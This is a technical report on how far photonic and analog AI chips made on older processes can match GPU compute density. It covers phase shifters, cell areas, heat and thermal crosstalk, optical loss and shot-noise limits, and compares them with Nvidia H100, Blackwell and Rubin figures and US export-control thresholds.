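# Size and density limits of photonic and analog AI chips made on older processes

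## What the chips are, and what they would have to match

Photonic and analog AI chips multiply matrices, the central calculation in artificial intelligence, by a physical process instead of digital logic. A photonic chip sends light through microscopic channels, called waveguides, which dim or mix the light in proportion to the numbers in the matrix. An analog memory chip sends currents through a grid of memory cells, and the currents add up on shared wires. Both ideas are decades old. Interest has returned because AI needs so much of this calculation, and because the usual chip for it, the graphics processing unit (GPU), depends on the smallest transistors that any factory can print. Few factories can print them, and the United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips made with them. Light and analog currents do not need the smallest transistors to multiply, so a country or company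 without an advanced factory might try to build AI computing power this way. How practical that would be depends largely on size.

### One small multiplication on three kinds of hardware

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a grid of numbers (a matrix), applies a simple function to the result and passes it on. The entries of the grid are the network's weights, the values it learned in training. According to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), this multiplication underlies the convolutions of image networks, the linear projections of language models and the attention scores that relate the words of a text to one another, and it makes up the vast majority of the work of running a trained model. The paper adds that large models tolerate low numerical precision very well, which is why analog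 hardware is worth considering at all.

Take a matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the input vector (5, 6). The answer has two entries:

2 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 16
3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

That makes four multiplications, each followed by an addition to a running total. Engineers call the pair a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. Multiplying a vector by an *n* × *n* matrix takes *n*² MACs, so a layer 8,000 wide takes 64 million for each vector.

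A GPU fetches the weights and inputs from memory as bits and feeds them to digital multipliers and adders, each a block of perhaps a few thousand transistors. The chip has as many of these blocks as will fit, and each runs about two billion times a second. Raising throughput per square millimetre therefore requires more transistors per square millimetre, a faster clock or simpler arithmetic.

A photonic tensor core is the block of a photonic chip that multiplies a vector by a matrix. It might do the same sum as follows. Two lasers of slightly different colours carry the inputs as 10 and 12 milliwatts of light. A splitter divides each colour equally between two waveguides, so each waveguide receives 5 milliwatts of the first colour and 6 of the second. The first waveguide has two microrings, small ring-shaped waveguides that each act on only one colour. One lets through 20% of the first colour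 and the other lets through 10% of the second. A photodetector at the end responds to both colours alike, so it measures their total power, 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 milliwatts. On the second waveguide, the rings let through 30% and 40%, and the detector receives 1.5 + 2.4 = 3.9 milliwatts. The two results match the 16 and 39 from the earlier sum at one tenth of the scale.

Other photonic chips use Mach-Zehnder interferometers (MZIs), circuits that split light into two arms, shift the phase in one or both, and recombine them. The amplitudes of the light waves represent the numbers, and an MZI applies a rotation to a pair of inputs. Any 2 by 2 matrix can be broken down into a rotation, a separate stretch of each of the two numbers, and another rotation (sometimes with a change of sign). In the example, the first rotation is about 49 degrees, the stretches are 5.40 and 0.93, and the second rotation is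 67.5 degrees in the opposite direction. Passive optics cannot amplify light, so the chip would scale the stretches down to 1 and 0.17, and the electronics would scale the result back up. Larger matrices need a mesh of MZIs.

An analog array stores each weight as a conductance, the ease with which a memory cell passes current. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance. If the four cells have conductances of 2, 1, 3 and 4 microsiemens and the inputs are 50 and 60 millivolts, the two currents on the first output wire add up to 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 microamperes, and those on the second to 0.15 + 0.24 = 0.39 microamperes. The weights stay in place while the inputs change, an arrangement called weight-stationary. It suits fixed weights better than attention, in which both sides of the multiplication change with every new text.

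In both schemes, designers usually handle negative weights with a second cell or detector whose output the circuit subtracts. Both also need digital-to-analog converters (DACs) at their inputs to turn stored numbers into light or voltage, and analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) at their outputs to read the answers. The 2 by 2 case needs four converters for four MACs, while a 100 by 100 array performs 10,000 MACs with about 200 converters. Much of the appeal of these schemes is that, in an *n* by *n* array, the number of converters grows with *n* while the number of MACs grows with *n*².

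### Operations, bits and square millimetres

Manufacturers state speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. Qualcomm (2024) counts additions and multiplications as separate operations, so one MAC is two operations. Texas Instruments (2023) describes a vision processor that performs 32 × 32 = 1,024 MACs per clock tick, which is about 2 TOPS at a billion ticks a second. Comparing a laboratory result in MACs directly with a datasheet figure in operations therefore introduces a factor-of-two error.

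Advertised GPU speeds can differ by another factor of two depending on whether they are "sparse" or "dense". Nvidia's recent GPUs can skip half the multiplications if the programmer first forces two of every four weights to zero, and the company long advertised the doubled figure. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) treats the dense figure, with nothing skipped, as the true performance of the hardware, and warns that sparsity tends to reduce accuracy. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that programmers basically ignored the feature. Every GPU figure below is dense.

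A TOPS figure means little without the number of bits. Eight bits distinguish 256 values. A digital chip only needs enough wiring to carry the eight bits, but an analog chip has to keep 256 levels of light or current apart despite noise. If 4 milliwatts were the full scale of the photonic example, neighbouring levels would be only 0.016 milliwatts apart. A 4-bit chip has to separate only 16 levels, which is easier, so its TOPS are not interchangeable with 8-bit TOPS.

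Compute density is TOPS divided by chip area in square millimetres. Zhu and colleagues define it as sustained throughput over the integrated area, including peripheral circuits, but they find that published photonic results differ widely in what they count. Suppose an optical core of 1 mm² delivers 5 TOPS and needs 9 mm² of converters and drivers. Its density is 5 TOPS/mm² if only the core is counted, or 0.5 TOPS/mm² over the full 10 mm² that a wafer buyer pays for.

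A "node" is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a length in nanometres that no longer matches any one feature on the chip. Here, "mature" nodes are 28 nm and older. Processes of 12 to 16 nm fall between mature and advanced, and are referred to here by name.

### Why newer factories help transistors and hardly help optics

Transistors in digital chips act as switches, and they still work when made smaller, so newer processes can fit more of them in the same area. *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, from the hardware site Wccftech, lists transistor counts and die areas for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The 28 nm Tesla M40 has 8 billion transistors on 601 mm², or about 13 million per square millimetre. The density is 25 million for the 16 nm P100, 66 million for the 7 nm A100 and 98 million for the 4 nm H100. A digital designer who has to go back from 4 nm to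 28 nm therefore gets less than a seventh of the transistors in the same area.

The wavelength of light limits how small photonic components can be. The usual infrared wavelength of 1.55 micrometres shortens to roughly 0.45 micrometres inside silicon, and a waveguide much narrower than that no longer confines the light. A better factory can make the walls smoother and the dimensions more exact, but it cannot shorten the wavelength. Zhu and colleagues put modern transistor density at around 10 billion per square centimetre, which matches the H100's, and the density of photonic components at orders of magnitude less.

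A converter's digital logic shrinks like any other, but its precision parts gain little from a newer process. An ADC has to hold a voltage steady on a capacitor, and reducing the thermal noise on that capacitor requires more capacitance, which generally takes more area. Pairs of transistors that must behave identically also match better when they are large. Newer processes run at lower voltages too, which leaves less room between signal levels.

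So a photonic chip from an old factory gives up little compared with one from a new factory. But photonic chips have far fewer components than electronic ones, and they can't catch up by shrinking them. Zhu and colleagues object that component density is the wrong proxy for throughput, because one waveguide can carry many wavelengths at once (multiplexing) and optical signals can run faster than the few gigahertz that usually limit electrical signalling. Their standard test case is an 8 by 8 core with 12 wavelengths at 5 GHz and 8 bits. If every wavelength carried its own vector, which not all designs allow, such a core would perform 64 × 12 × 5 billion MACs a second, or 7.7 TOPS. It would take nearly 260 of them to equal one H100. The objection is fair when chips are compared by component count, but it doesn't apply to compute density, which already includes the gains from multiple wavelengths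 and faster signals.

### The GPUs to beat

Most discussions of AI computing use Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, as the unit of comparison. Nvidia lists it at 3,958 TOPS for 8-bit work with sparsity, or 1,979 TOPS without it (dense), and at up to 700 watts. The die is 814 mm², so the dense figure works out to 2.4 TOPS/mm², counting the area used by on-chip memory and input and output circuits.

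Nvidia has not published die areas for the two later generations, Blackwell and Rubin, so they have to be estimated. Each chip joins two dies of about the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. That limit is around 858 mm², according to a magazine article on Readly (2024), so two dies cover at most about 1,716 mm². Nvidia lists 720 petaflops of sparse 8-bit throughput for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, which works out to 5,000 TOPS dense per GPU. Rubin is the newest generation on sale in late 2026, and Nvidia rates it at 17.5 petaflops dense, or 17,500 TOPS.

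| | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 4 nm | 4 nm | 3 nm |
| Area of main dies | 814 mm² | up to about 1,716 mm² | up to about 1,716 mm² |
| Dense 8-bit throughput | 1,979 TOPS | 5,000 TOPS | 17,500 TOPS |
| Power | up to 700 W | 1,000 to 1,400 W across the Blackwell family | 1,800 or 2,300 W, by power setting |
| Compute density | 2.4 TOPS/mm² | about 2.9 TOPS/mm² or more | about 10 TOPS/mm² or more |

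Rubin's density is slightly overstated because the area excludes some input and output circuits that Nvidia moved onto separate small chips. Even so, the jump is larger than the new process can explain. Rubin has 336 billion transistors. That is about twice as many per square millimetre as the H100, but Rubin has more than four times the 8-bit throughput per square millimetre. Much of the remaining gain comes from design. Chu and colleagues describe a chip with 224 processing blocks, each of which can do 32,768 4-bit MACs per tick at 2.38 GHz. That gives 35,000 TOPS at 4 bits and half as much at 8. Nvidia doubled the width of these low-precision units over Blackwell and left the 16-bit units unchanged.

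The 8-bit figures for Rubin are for floating-point numbers (FP8), which space their 256 values unevenly to cover a wide range. The H100 ran whole-number arithmetic (INT8) as fast as FP8, but Nvidia has since almost entirely dropped INT8. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputer hardware, lists Rubin at only 250 TOPS for it. Analog chips are often rated in whole-number precision, so comparing them with Rubin on INT8 alone would make them look 70 times better than comparing them on FP8. That difference doesn't matter to a user who can choose the format.

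### Two reference clusters

US export controls measure chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security defines in a technical note to entry 3A090 of its control list, as BIS (2026) note in a later rule. The formula is

TPP = TOPS × bit length

with dense TOPS, and with the bit length that gives the highest result. An H100 has 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP. At 16 bits it runs half as fast and the product comes out the same. The formula also gives a rough exchange rate for low-precision hardware, since a 4-bit chip needs twice the TOPS of an 8-bit chip to reach the same TPP.

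The small reference cluster has 12 million TPP. A US rule of November 2026 requires licences above that threshold for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An H100 has 15,832 TPP, so the cluster is equivalent to about 758 of them. Together they perform 1.5 million TOPS at 8 bits, draw about 530 kilowatts and contain 0.62 square metres of GPU silicon, about the area of a small desk. Reaching the same total TPP takes 300 Blackwell GPUs or 86 Rubins, so a single rack of 72 Rubins falls just short.

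The large reference cluster represents a frontier-scale installation with one million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one equivalent as the peak performance of one H100. The cluster's total is about 15.8 billion TPP, or 1,300 times that of the small cluster. If it were built from actual H100s, it would contain 814 square metres of GPU silicon, and the GPUs alone would draw 700 megawatts.

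Such a machine would no longer be the largest. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, first, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is second with 1.019 million, about the size of the large cluster. These are outside estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. By Epoch AI's count, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a cluster of a million H100-equivalents will fall further behind the largest sites.

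The figures for both clusters cover only peak arithmetic. A rival machine could reach 12 million TPP and still lack the memory or internal connections to run a large model well, so matching that number is a minimum. The silicon area needed to match it is the required TOPS divided by the compute density of the whole chip, and photonic and analog devices have large parts that shrink slowly. Can higher speed or greater numbers make up for their low density?

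## Size and heat of optical components

A photonic core is a grid of weights, each with its own patch of optical hardware. The core's compute density depends on the patch's size and how often new inputs pass through it.

### Waveguides, bends and couplers

A silicon waveguide is a strip of silicon embedded in glass. It holds light because silicon's refractive index, the factor by which a material slows light, is about 3.5, much higher than glass's 1.4. The strips in *Ultra-compact nonvolatile phase shifter based on electrically reprogrammable transparent phase change materials* (Ríos, Du and colleagues, 2021) are 500 nanometres wide and 220 nanometres thick, which are typical dimensions. Some of the light always travels just outside the strip, fading over a few tenths of a micrometre. More of the light travels outside a narrower strip, which limits how narrow the strip can be.

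The tails also limit how closely waveguides can run. Two strips that run parallel over a long stretch need a gap of a micrometre or more, or light leaks from one into the other. Directional couplers use this leakage to split light. They bring two waveguides within a fraction of a micrometre of each other for several micrometres or more, and bends then have to separate them.

Light leaks into the surrounding glass in a tight bend, which limits how small a ring can be. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) puts the smallest possible radius in silicon at about 3 micrometres, and adds that practical microrings are usually larger because a longer path is easier to tune. The smallest ring fills a square of about 36 µm². At the H100's density, some 3,500 transistors fit in that square, roughly enough for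 one digital multiplier and adder. Fewer than 500 fit at 28 nm, so the ring compares much better with digital logic made on that older process, although a working weight needs a good deal more than the bare ring.

### How long a phase shifter has to be

A phase shifter sets the weight in an MZI or a microring by changing the refractive index along a stretch of waveguide. The delay it produces is

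Δφ = 2πΔnL/λ

where Δn is the change in index, L the length of the stretch and λ the wavelength in vacuum. An MZI goes from fully open to fully closed when the delay in one arm changes by half a wave, or π. Setting Δφ to π gives L = λ/(2Δn), so a material that responds ten times as strongly allows a phase shifter one tenth as long.

Heat is the usual way to change the index because every foundry platform offers heaters and they add no optical loss of their own, according to *Roadmapping the Next Generation of Silicon Photonics* (2023). The index of silicon rises by 0.000186 per degree, so warming it by 68 degrees raises the index by 0.0126, for which the formula gives a length of 61.5 micrometres. In *Efficient, Compact and Low Loss Thermo-Optic Phase Shifter in Silicon*, Harris, Ma and colleagues (2014) built a heater of almost exactly this length, which draws 24.8 milliwatts to hold a shift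 of π. A heater half as long would need twice the temperature rise for the same shift.

Other mechanisms avoid the heat. Injecting electric charge into the waveguide, or depleting it of charge, changes the index within nanoseconds or picoseconds, but the charges also absorb light. A voltage directly changes the index of lithium niobate, a crystal, but only by about 0.00015, so the formula gives a length of 5.2 millimetres. Phase-change materials switch between a crystalline and a glassy state and stay in whichever state the last pulse left them. Ríos and colleagues laid a 30-nanometre film of the phase-change material antimony selenide on a waveguide. Switching the film changes the waveguide's effective index by 0.071, which reduces the length to 11 micrometres.

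Ríos and colleagues compare the devices as follows. A loss of 3 decibels (dB) is half the light.

| Mechanism | Length for a shift of π | Response time | Light lost | Power to hold the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating (doped silicon) | 62 µm | 2.7 µs | 0.23 dB | 25 mW |
| Charge injection | 400 µm | 24 ns | 2 dB | 1.7 mW |
| Charge depletion | 1,500 µm | 15.5 ps | 3.6 dB | almost none in the device itself |
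| Lithium niobate | 5,000 µm | 3.5 ps | 2.5 dB | 53 mW |
| Phase change | 11 µm | 0.8 µs to 1 ms | 0.36 dB | none |

The figure for lithium niobate depends on the drive circuit, since the crystal itself passes almost no current.

The two fastest mechanisms also need the longest devices, but a weight-stationary core needs speed only at its inputs. An *n* by *n* core has *n* input modulators, which must be fast, and *n*² weights, which can be slow. Heaters therefore suit the weights, and charge or lithium niobate suits the inputs.

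Phase-change weights look even better, since they are short and need no power to hold their values, but they have had little testing. Ríos and colleagues switched theirs a little over 250 times, the most their equipment allowed, and cite 4,000 cycles in an earlier experiment with laser pulses. A core that rewrote its weights a thousand times a second would reach 4,000 cycles in four seconds. A full rewrite also takes up to 38 microjoules, as much energy as the 25-milliwatt heater uses in 1.5 milliseconds. The material therefore suits weights that rarely change. It does not need an advanced factory. The doped silicon came from a 90 nm production line, although patterning the waveguides and the film took two steps of electron-beam lithography, which is slow.

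Phase shifters can also use tiny moving parts. An electromechanical shifter in the same comparison is 84 micrometres long, loses 0.47 dB and needs almost no power to hold its position. However, *Supporting quantum technologies with an ultra-low loss silicon photonics platform* (2022) says that no platform has a phase shifter that is at once small, fast, low-power and nearly lossless.

### From phase shifter to cell

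A weight also needs couplers, bends, electrical contacts and some clearance from its neighbours. Foundry libraries, the catalogues of ready-made parts that most designers use, show how much area this adds. *Integrated multi-operand optical neurons for scalable and hardware-efficient deep learning* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) lists parts from AIM Photonics, an American foundry. A heater-tuned MZI measures 550 by 127 micrometres, or about 70,000 µm². A fast MZI modulator measures 1,600 by 460 micrometres, or 736,000 µm². A microring filter fits in a square 16 micrometres on a side, or 256 µm².

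A 128 by 128 matrix needs 16,384 of the heater-tuned MZIs. They would cover 1,144 mm², more than a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume much smaller cells. They allow 900 µm² for a microring weight. In an MZI mesh, they allow 2,000 µm² for each phase shifter with a heater and 900 µm² for each with a phase-change film. In a crossbar, a grid in which a tunable absorber at each crossing sets the weight, they allow 4,000 µm² for an absorber that needs constant power and 500 µm² for a phase-change one. At the edge of the core, they assume about 40,000 µm² per input modulator and 10,000 µm² per photodetector. A 128 by 128 core needs only 128 of each, which take up about 6.4 mm² in total, compared with 33 mm² for 16,384 phase shifters with heaters.

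These cell areas are optimistic. The library MZI is 35 times as large as the 2,000 µm² heater cell, or about 17 times as large per phase shifter if it holds two. The phase-change cell's area also depends partly on future packaging. Ríos and colleagues built a chip with contact pads larger than 1 mm² each, and they expect vertical connections in stacked chips to reduce the footprint to 20 by 20 micrometres.

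### The ceiling on density

In one tick of the clock, each cell performs one MAC, or two operations. A core with cells of area *A* and an input rate of *f* therefore has a compute density of at most

D = 2f/A

A 2,000 µm² cell running at 10 GHz performs 20 billion operations a second. A square millimetre holds 500 of these cells, which gives 10 TOPS/mm², or 1 TOPS/mm² at 1 GHz. The table applies the formula to each cell. The figures are for 8-bit inputs and outputs with weights equivalent to about 4 bits, the precision that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume.

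| Cell | Area | Ceiling at 1 GHz | Ceiling at 10 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbar, phase-change | 500 µm² | 4 TOPS/mm² | 40 TOPS/mm² |
| Microring, or MZI mesh with phase-change shifters | 900 µm² | 2.2 TOPS/mm² | 22 TOPS/mm² |
| MZI mesh with heaters | 2,000 µm² | 1 TOPS/mm² | 10 TOPS/mm² |
| Crossbar, constant power | 4,000 µm² | 0.5 TOPS/mm² | 5 TOPS/mm² |
| Heater-tuned MZI from the AIM library | 70,000 µm² | 0.03 TOPS/mm² | 0.3 TOPS/mm² |

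The H100 reaches 2.4 TOPS/mm² and Rubin about 10, both averaged over the whole die. At 1 GHz, only the phase-change crossbar beats the H100. At 10 GHz, all four assumed cells beat it, but the library part is still far below it.

Clock rate matters as much as size, since running ten times as fast has the same effect on the ceiling as shrinking the cell to a tenth of its size. For optics, raising the clock rate is also more promising than shrinking the cell. Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Photonic-Electronic Integrated Circuits for High-Performance Computing and AI Accelerator* that the power of a transistor circuit rises with roughly the cube of its clock frequency, while that of a photonic-electronic circuit rises only in proportion to it. The modulators, detectors and converters limit the clock rate. The slow heaters do not, because the weights stay fixed while the inputs change.

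Microrings are an exception, because their size and speed are linked. Each ring has to respond evenly across its signal's full bandwidth, which takes a resonance about ten times as wide as the signal. The rings on one waveguide must also share a limited range of frequencies, about 1 terahertz for typical silicon rings. That leaves room for 100 inputs at 1 GHz but only 10 at 10 GHz, and modulators, detectors and converters take up much of the area of a core that small. Smaller rings have a wider range, which is one reason to bend waveguides as tightly as possible.

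For a single stream of inputs, 2f/A is a hard upper bound on the density of any core in which each cell does one MAC per tick. Converters, memory and wiring can only lower the density. Sending several wavelengths through the same cells, each with its own inputs, multiplies the bound by the number of wavelengths, but also multiplies the number of modulators and detectors. Device physics does not determine how far below the bound a finished chip falls. Zhu and colleagues point out that system-level energy and throughput also depend on how a core encodes its weights and how often the workload changes them.

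### Heat from thousands of weights

The core in the table with 2,000 µm² heater cells has a heat problem even without converters. A 128 by 128 core has 16,384 heaters, which draw 410 watts at 25 milliwatts each and occupy 32.8 mm². Its power density is therefore 12.5 watts per square millimetre, compared with 0.86 for an H100 at full load, which spreads 700 watts over 814 mm².

Some weights need less than a shift of π, so the average heater may draw less than 25 milliwatts. Even at half that power, the core would have seven times the H100's power density. Matching the H100 at 25 milliwatts would require about 29,000 µm² per heater, which would lower the compute density ceiling at 10 GHz from 10 to 0.7 TOPS/mm². The library MZI's large size is therefore partly justified, since a 25-milliwatt heater spread over its 70,000 µm² produces only 0.36 watts per square millimetre.

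The heaters' total power also limits the core's efficiency. At 10 GHz the core would perform 328 TOPS, and the heaters alone would limit it to 0.8 TOPS per watt, compared with 2.8 for a complete H100. At 1 GHz the limit would fall to 0.08 TOPS per watt, because the heaters draw the same power at any input rate.

Better heaters help. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume only 2 milliwatts for a microring, which acts on light that circulates many times and so needs a smaller shift. In a 900 µm² cell that is still 2.2 watts per square millimetre. Designers can also remove the glass and silicon around a waveguide so that less heat escapes. A table in Harris and colleagues includes a suspended heater that needs just 0.49 milliwatts for a shift of π. It is 1 millimetre long and takes 144 microseconds to respond, about 50 times as long as their own device. They explain the trade-off with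 the relation

P = HΔT/τ

where P is the power for a shift of π, H the heat capacity of the warmed region, ΔT the temperature rise and τ the response time. Better insulation lowers the power and lengthens the response time by the same factor. For weights that rarely change, that is a good bargain.

Folding a waveguide also reduces the area it needs for a given length. *Efficient and compact thermo-optic phase shifter in silicon-rich silicon nitride* (2021) describes a 1.2-millimetre heated waveguide wound into a square 65 micrometres on each side, or about 4,200 µm².

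### Heat that reaches the neighbours

Heat from one phase shifter also warms the waveguides around it and changes their weights, an effect called thermal crosstalk. Wang and Hu (2025), in *Photonics and microwaves merge to improve computing flexibility*, write that it limits the density and reduces the accuracy of heated microring arrays, the design most photonic computing chips use.

The largest measured thermal crosstalk is in circuits written into glass with a laser. In *Low power reconfigurability and reduced crosstalk in integrated photonic circuits* (2020), a heater that shifted the phase of its own MZI by 2π also shifted that of a neighbour 254 micrometres away by 3.64 radians, more than half as much. Trenches cut the unwanted shift to 0.23 radians, or 3.7% of the intended one. *Toward Higher Integration Density in Femtosecond-Laser-Written Programmable Photonic Circuits* (2023) reports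 that at a closer spacing of 160 micrometres, about 20% of the shift reached the nearest neighbour even with trenches. An 8-bit weight spread over a range of π has steps of about 0.012 radians, so even a shift of 0.23 radians would move it by about 19 steps.

These distances do not apply to silicon chips, because their silicon base conducts heat away far better than glass and their parts sit much closer together. Harris and colleagues placed heaters at six distances from a silicon waveguide, from 1 to 32 micrometres, so designers could look up the spacing they need. Trenches work less well when silicon remains beneath them. In a simulation in *Resource-efficient crosstalk mitigation for the high-fidelity operation of photonic integrated circuits* (2025), trenches 200 micrometres deep separated waveguides 45 micrometres apart, but heat still reached neighbouring waveguides through the silicon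 underneath.

Thermal crosstalk is predictable. *Thermal tuners on a Silicon Nitride platform* (2016) found that the share of heat reaching a neighbour is the same at every power level, so an operator can measure the shares once and calculate all the heater settings together. Suppose two neighbouring heaters each pass 20% of their shift to the other, and the target shifts are 1.0 and 0.5 radians. Setting each heater to its own target would produce shifts of 1.1 and 0.7 radians. Solving *x* + 0.2*y* = 1.0 and 0.2*x* + *y* = 0.5 gives settings of about 0.94 and 0.31 radians, which produce the target shifts.

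The method needs extra power when the solution is negative, because a heater cannot cool. If the second target were only 0.1 radians, for example, the operator would have to add a full turn of 2π, which would take about 50 milliwatts with the heater described above. With 16,384 heaters, the method involves 268 million pairwise shares, although most pairs are too far apart to matter. Every new set of weights also needs a new correction, which is itself a matrix multiplication. Phase-change weights avoid most of these problems because they give off heat only during writing.

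### Attempts at a smaller cell

Feng and colleagues propose a multi-operand MZI that does more computation per device. Each arm has several short phase shifters in a row, each with its own signal. Their delays add up, so a single MZI can sum many products. The team built a four-operand version and used it, piece by piece, to run a small network that recognises house numbers. Electronics multiplied each weight by its input before the signal reached the chip, so the light did only the adding. The network was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 90.6% for an ideal version on a digital computer.

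The 128-operand version is only a projection. Feng and colleagues calculate that a 128 by 128 core would be 6.2 times smaller than an MZI mesh from the same library. By their dimensions, though, the 128 devices would still take about 169 mm², or 10,300 µm² per MAC. At 10 GHz, that limits the core to 1.9 TOPS/mm², below the H100. They project a 177-fold size reduction with plasmonic modulators, which squeeze light against metal and need an active length of only 15 micrometres. Such a modulator loses 92% of the light, which would be unworkable in a mesh, but in this core the light passes through only one.

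*Toward Large-Scale Photonics-Empowered AI Systems* (2026) reports a larger reduction, 511-fold, for a design called SCATTER. The design replaces foundry parts made for communications with smaller modulators that slow light, and leaves out some of the weights so that the rest can sit closer together without too much crosstalk. This is a design study, and much of the reduction comes from starting with large foundry parts. Shrinking the fast MZI in the AIM library 511-fold would give about 1,400 µm², which is within the range that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues already assume.

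In inverse design, software adjusts the shape of a small patch of silicon and glass until light leaves it in the desired directions. *Photonic systolic array for all-optical matrix-matrix multiplication* (Kim, Zhou and Yu, 2024) uses this method to design crossings, branches and splitters 3.5 micrometres on a side, and combines them into a cell 12.7 micrometres square, or 161 µm². Both factors of the multiplication arrive as light, so the cell would also suit attention. The paper's 4 by 4 array was simulated, not built. Its reported density of 6.2 quadrillion MACs per second per square millimetre, or 12,400 TOPS/mm², is based on a new pulse every picosecond (1 THz). At 10 GHz the same cell would reach 124 TOPS/mm², which would still be excellent. These densities exclude the area of the camera-like sensor above the chip that receives the light.

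The boldest claims come from Neurophos, a startup in Texas that replaces the waveguide mesh with a metasurface, a flat array of tiny resonators that alter the light falling on them. Yole Group says each resonator is much smaller than the wavelength and can control both the strength and the phase of the light. According to Tom's Hardware, the company's core has 1,000 by 1,000 elements in about 25 mm² and runs at 56 GHz. Each element therefore takes up about 25 µm², which gives a ceiling of 4,480 TOPS/mm² under the formula. This is higher than the ceiling for the heater cell at 10 GHz because each element takes up 1/80 of the area and runs 5.6 times as fast.

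Neurophos's chief executive, Patrick Bowen, told The Register that equivalent devices in standard silicon photonics are about 2 millimetres long, according to TechSpot. Neurophos says its own are 10,000 times smaller. The comparison is fair for fast modulators such as the one in the AIM library, but it overstates the gain for devices that hold weights, which can be slow, because the assumed phase-change crossbar cell is only 20 times as large as a Neurophos element.

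Outsiders have little information with which to check these numbers. xpu.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution* (2026) reports that the company has withheld the details of its metasurface, except to say that it contains standard foundry materials. The published speeds are also inconsistent. A single 1,024 by 1,024 array at 56 GHz would perform 117,000 TOPS. The server rating that xpu.pub reports works out to 250,000 TOPS per module at 4 bits, while Peddie, in *Neurophos CIM promises super high performance at a fraction of the power*, gives a target of 470,000. Several arrays per module might account for the difference. At 16 bits, the company rates the whole eight-module server at 1,600 TOPS, less than two H100s.

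According to *Neurophos raises $110M for photonic chips based around metamaterial modulators* (2026), Neurophos had not yet shipped a product but planned to offer hardware for evaluation during 2026 and commercial systems in 2028.

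## Optical loss, laser power and noise as limits on matrix size

A photonic core comes close to its density ceiling only if its matrix is large enough to spread the cost of its modulators, detectors and converters over many multiplications. Tsakyridis, Moralis-Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Photonic Neural Networks and Optics-informed Deep Learning Fundamentals*, write the energy per MAC in an *N* by *N* core as

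E = (P_in + P_out)/(N·f) + P_weight/f + P_laser/(N²·f)

where P_in and P_out are the power of the circuits for one input and one output, P_weight is the power that holds one weight, P_laser is the total laser power and *f* is the input rate. Going from an 8 by 8 core to a 128 by 128 core cuts the input and output cost per MAC to a sixteenth. The laser cost would fall even faster if the laser power stayed the same. It can't, because less of each input's light reaches each detector in a larger core.

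### How much light gets through

The losses of successive optical components add when expressed in decibels, because the fractions of light they transmit multiply. A loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the light, 20 dB a hundredth and 30 dB a thousandth.

The crossbar that Feldmann, Youngblood and colleagues built in *Parallel convolution processing using an integrated photonic tensor core* (2020) uses couplers to divide each input equally among *n* columns, so each column receives 1/*n* of the light. More couplers then merge *m* inputs onto one output waveguide. Only 1/*m* of the light remains after merging, because passive optics cannot combine independent beams in a single waveguide without loss. An *N* × *N* crossbar therefore passes 1/*N*² of the light from one input to one output, even with perfect components.

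Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues use the same law for crossbars and a different one for MZI meshes:

T = (1/N) · α^(N+1)

Here *T* is the share of light that gets from one input to one output, and α is the share that survives one tunable splitter. The factor 1/*N* again comes from dividing the light among the outputs. The exponent accounts for the light passing through up to *N* + 1 splitters in a row. A heater-tuned splitter is assumed to lose 0.23 dB, so α is about 0.95.

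In a mesh with *N* = 64, the division loses 18 dB and the 65 splitters lose 15 dB, for a total of 33 dB, which leaves one part in 2,000 of the light. At *N* = 128, the losses are 21 and 30 dB, and the total of 51 dB leaves one part in about 119,000. A crossbar loses 36 dB at 64 and 42 dB at 128. The mesh is slightly better at the smaller size and much worse at the larger one, because doubling the size of a crossbar always adds 6 dB, while doubling the size of a mesh doubles the decibels lost in its splitters. Small differences in splitter loss therefore have a large effect. Phase-change splitters at 0.3 dB would add another 9 dB of loss to a 128 by 128 mesh, which would then need eight times the laser power.

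Real layouts add losses that these formulas leave out. According to *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026), each waveguide crossing adds 0.02 to 0.1 dB of loss, so a path with 100 crossings loses an extra 2 to 10 dB. *SKYLIGHT* (2026), which proposes stacking waveguides in three dimensions to avoid crossings, cites an end-to-end loss of 89.8 dB for a large core without this stacking. Getting one microwatt through such a core would take nearly a kilowatt of laser light.

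### How much light the detector needs

Photons arrive at random moments, so a pulse that should contain *n* photons is typically off by about √*n*, an effect called shot noise. *Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation* (2023) gives the resulting signal-to-noise ratio as √*n*.

Suppose the detector has to tell 2^b levels apart. If the brightest level has *n* photons, the levels are *n*/2^b photons apart, and that gap has to be at least as large as the noise:

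n/2^b ≥ √n, so n ≥ 2^(2b)

This gives 256 photons for 4 bits and 65,536 for 8 bits, and every further bit quadruples the number. A photon at 1.55 micrometres carries 0.128 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule), so 65,536 of them carry 8.4 femtojoules. At 1 GHz, that is 8.4 microwatts at each detector.

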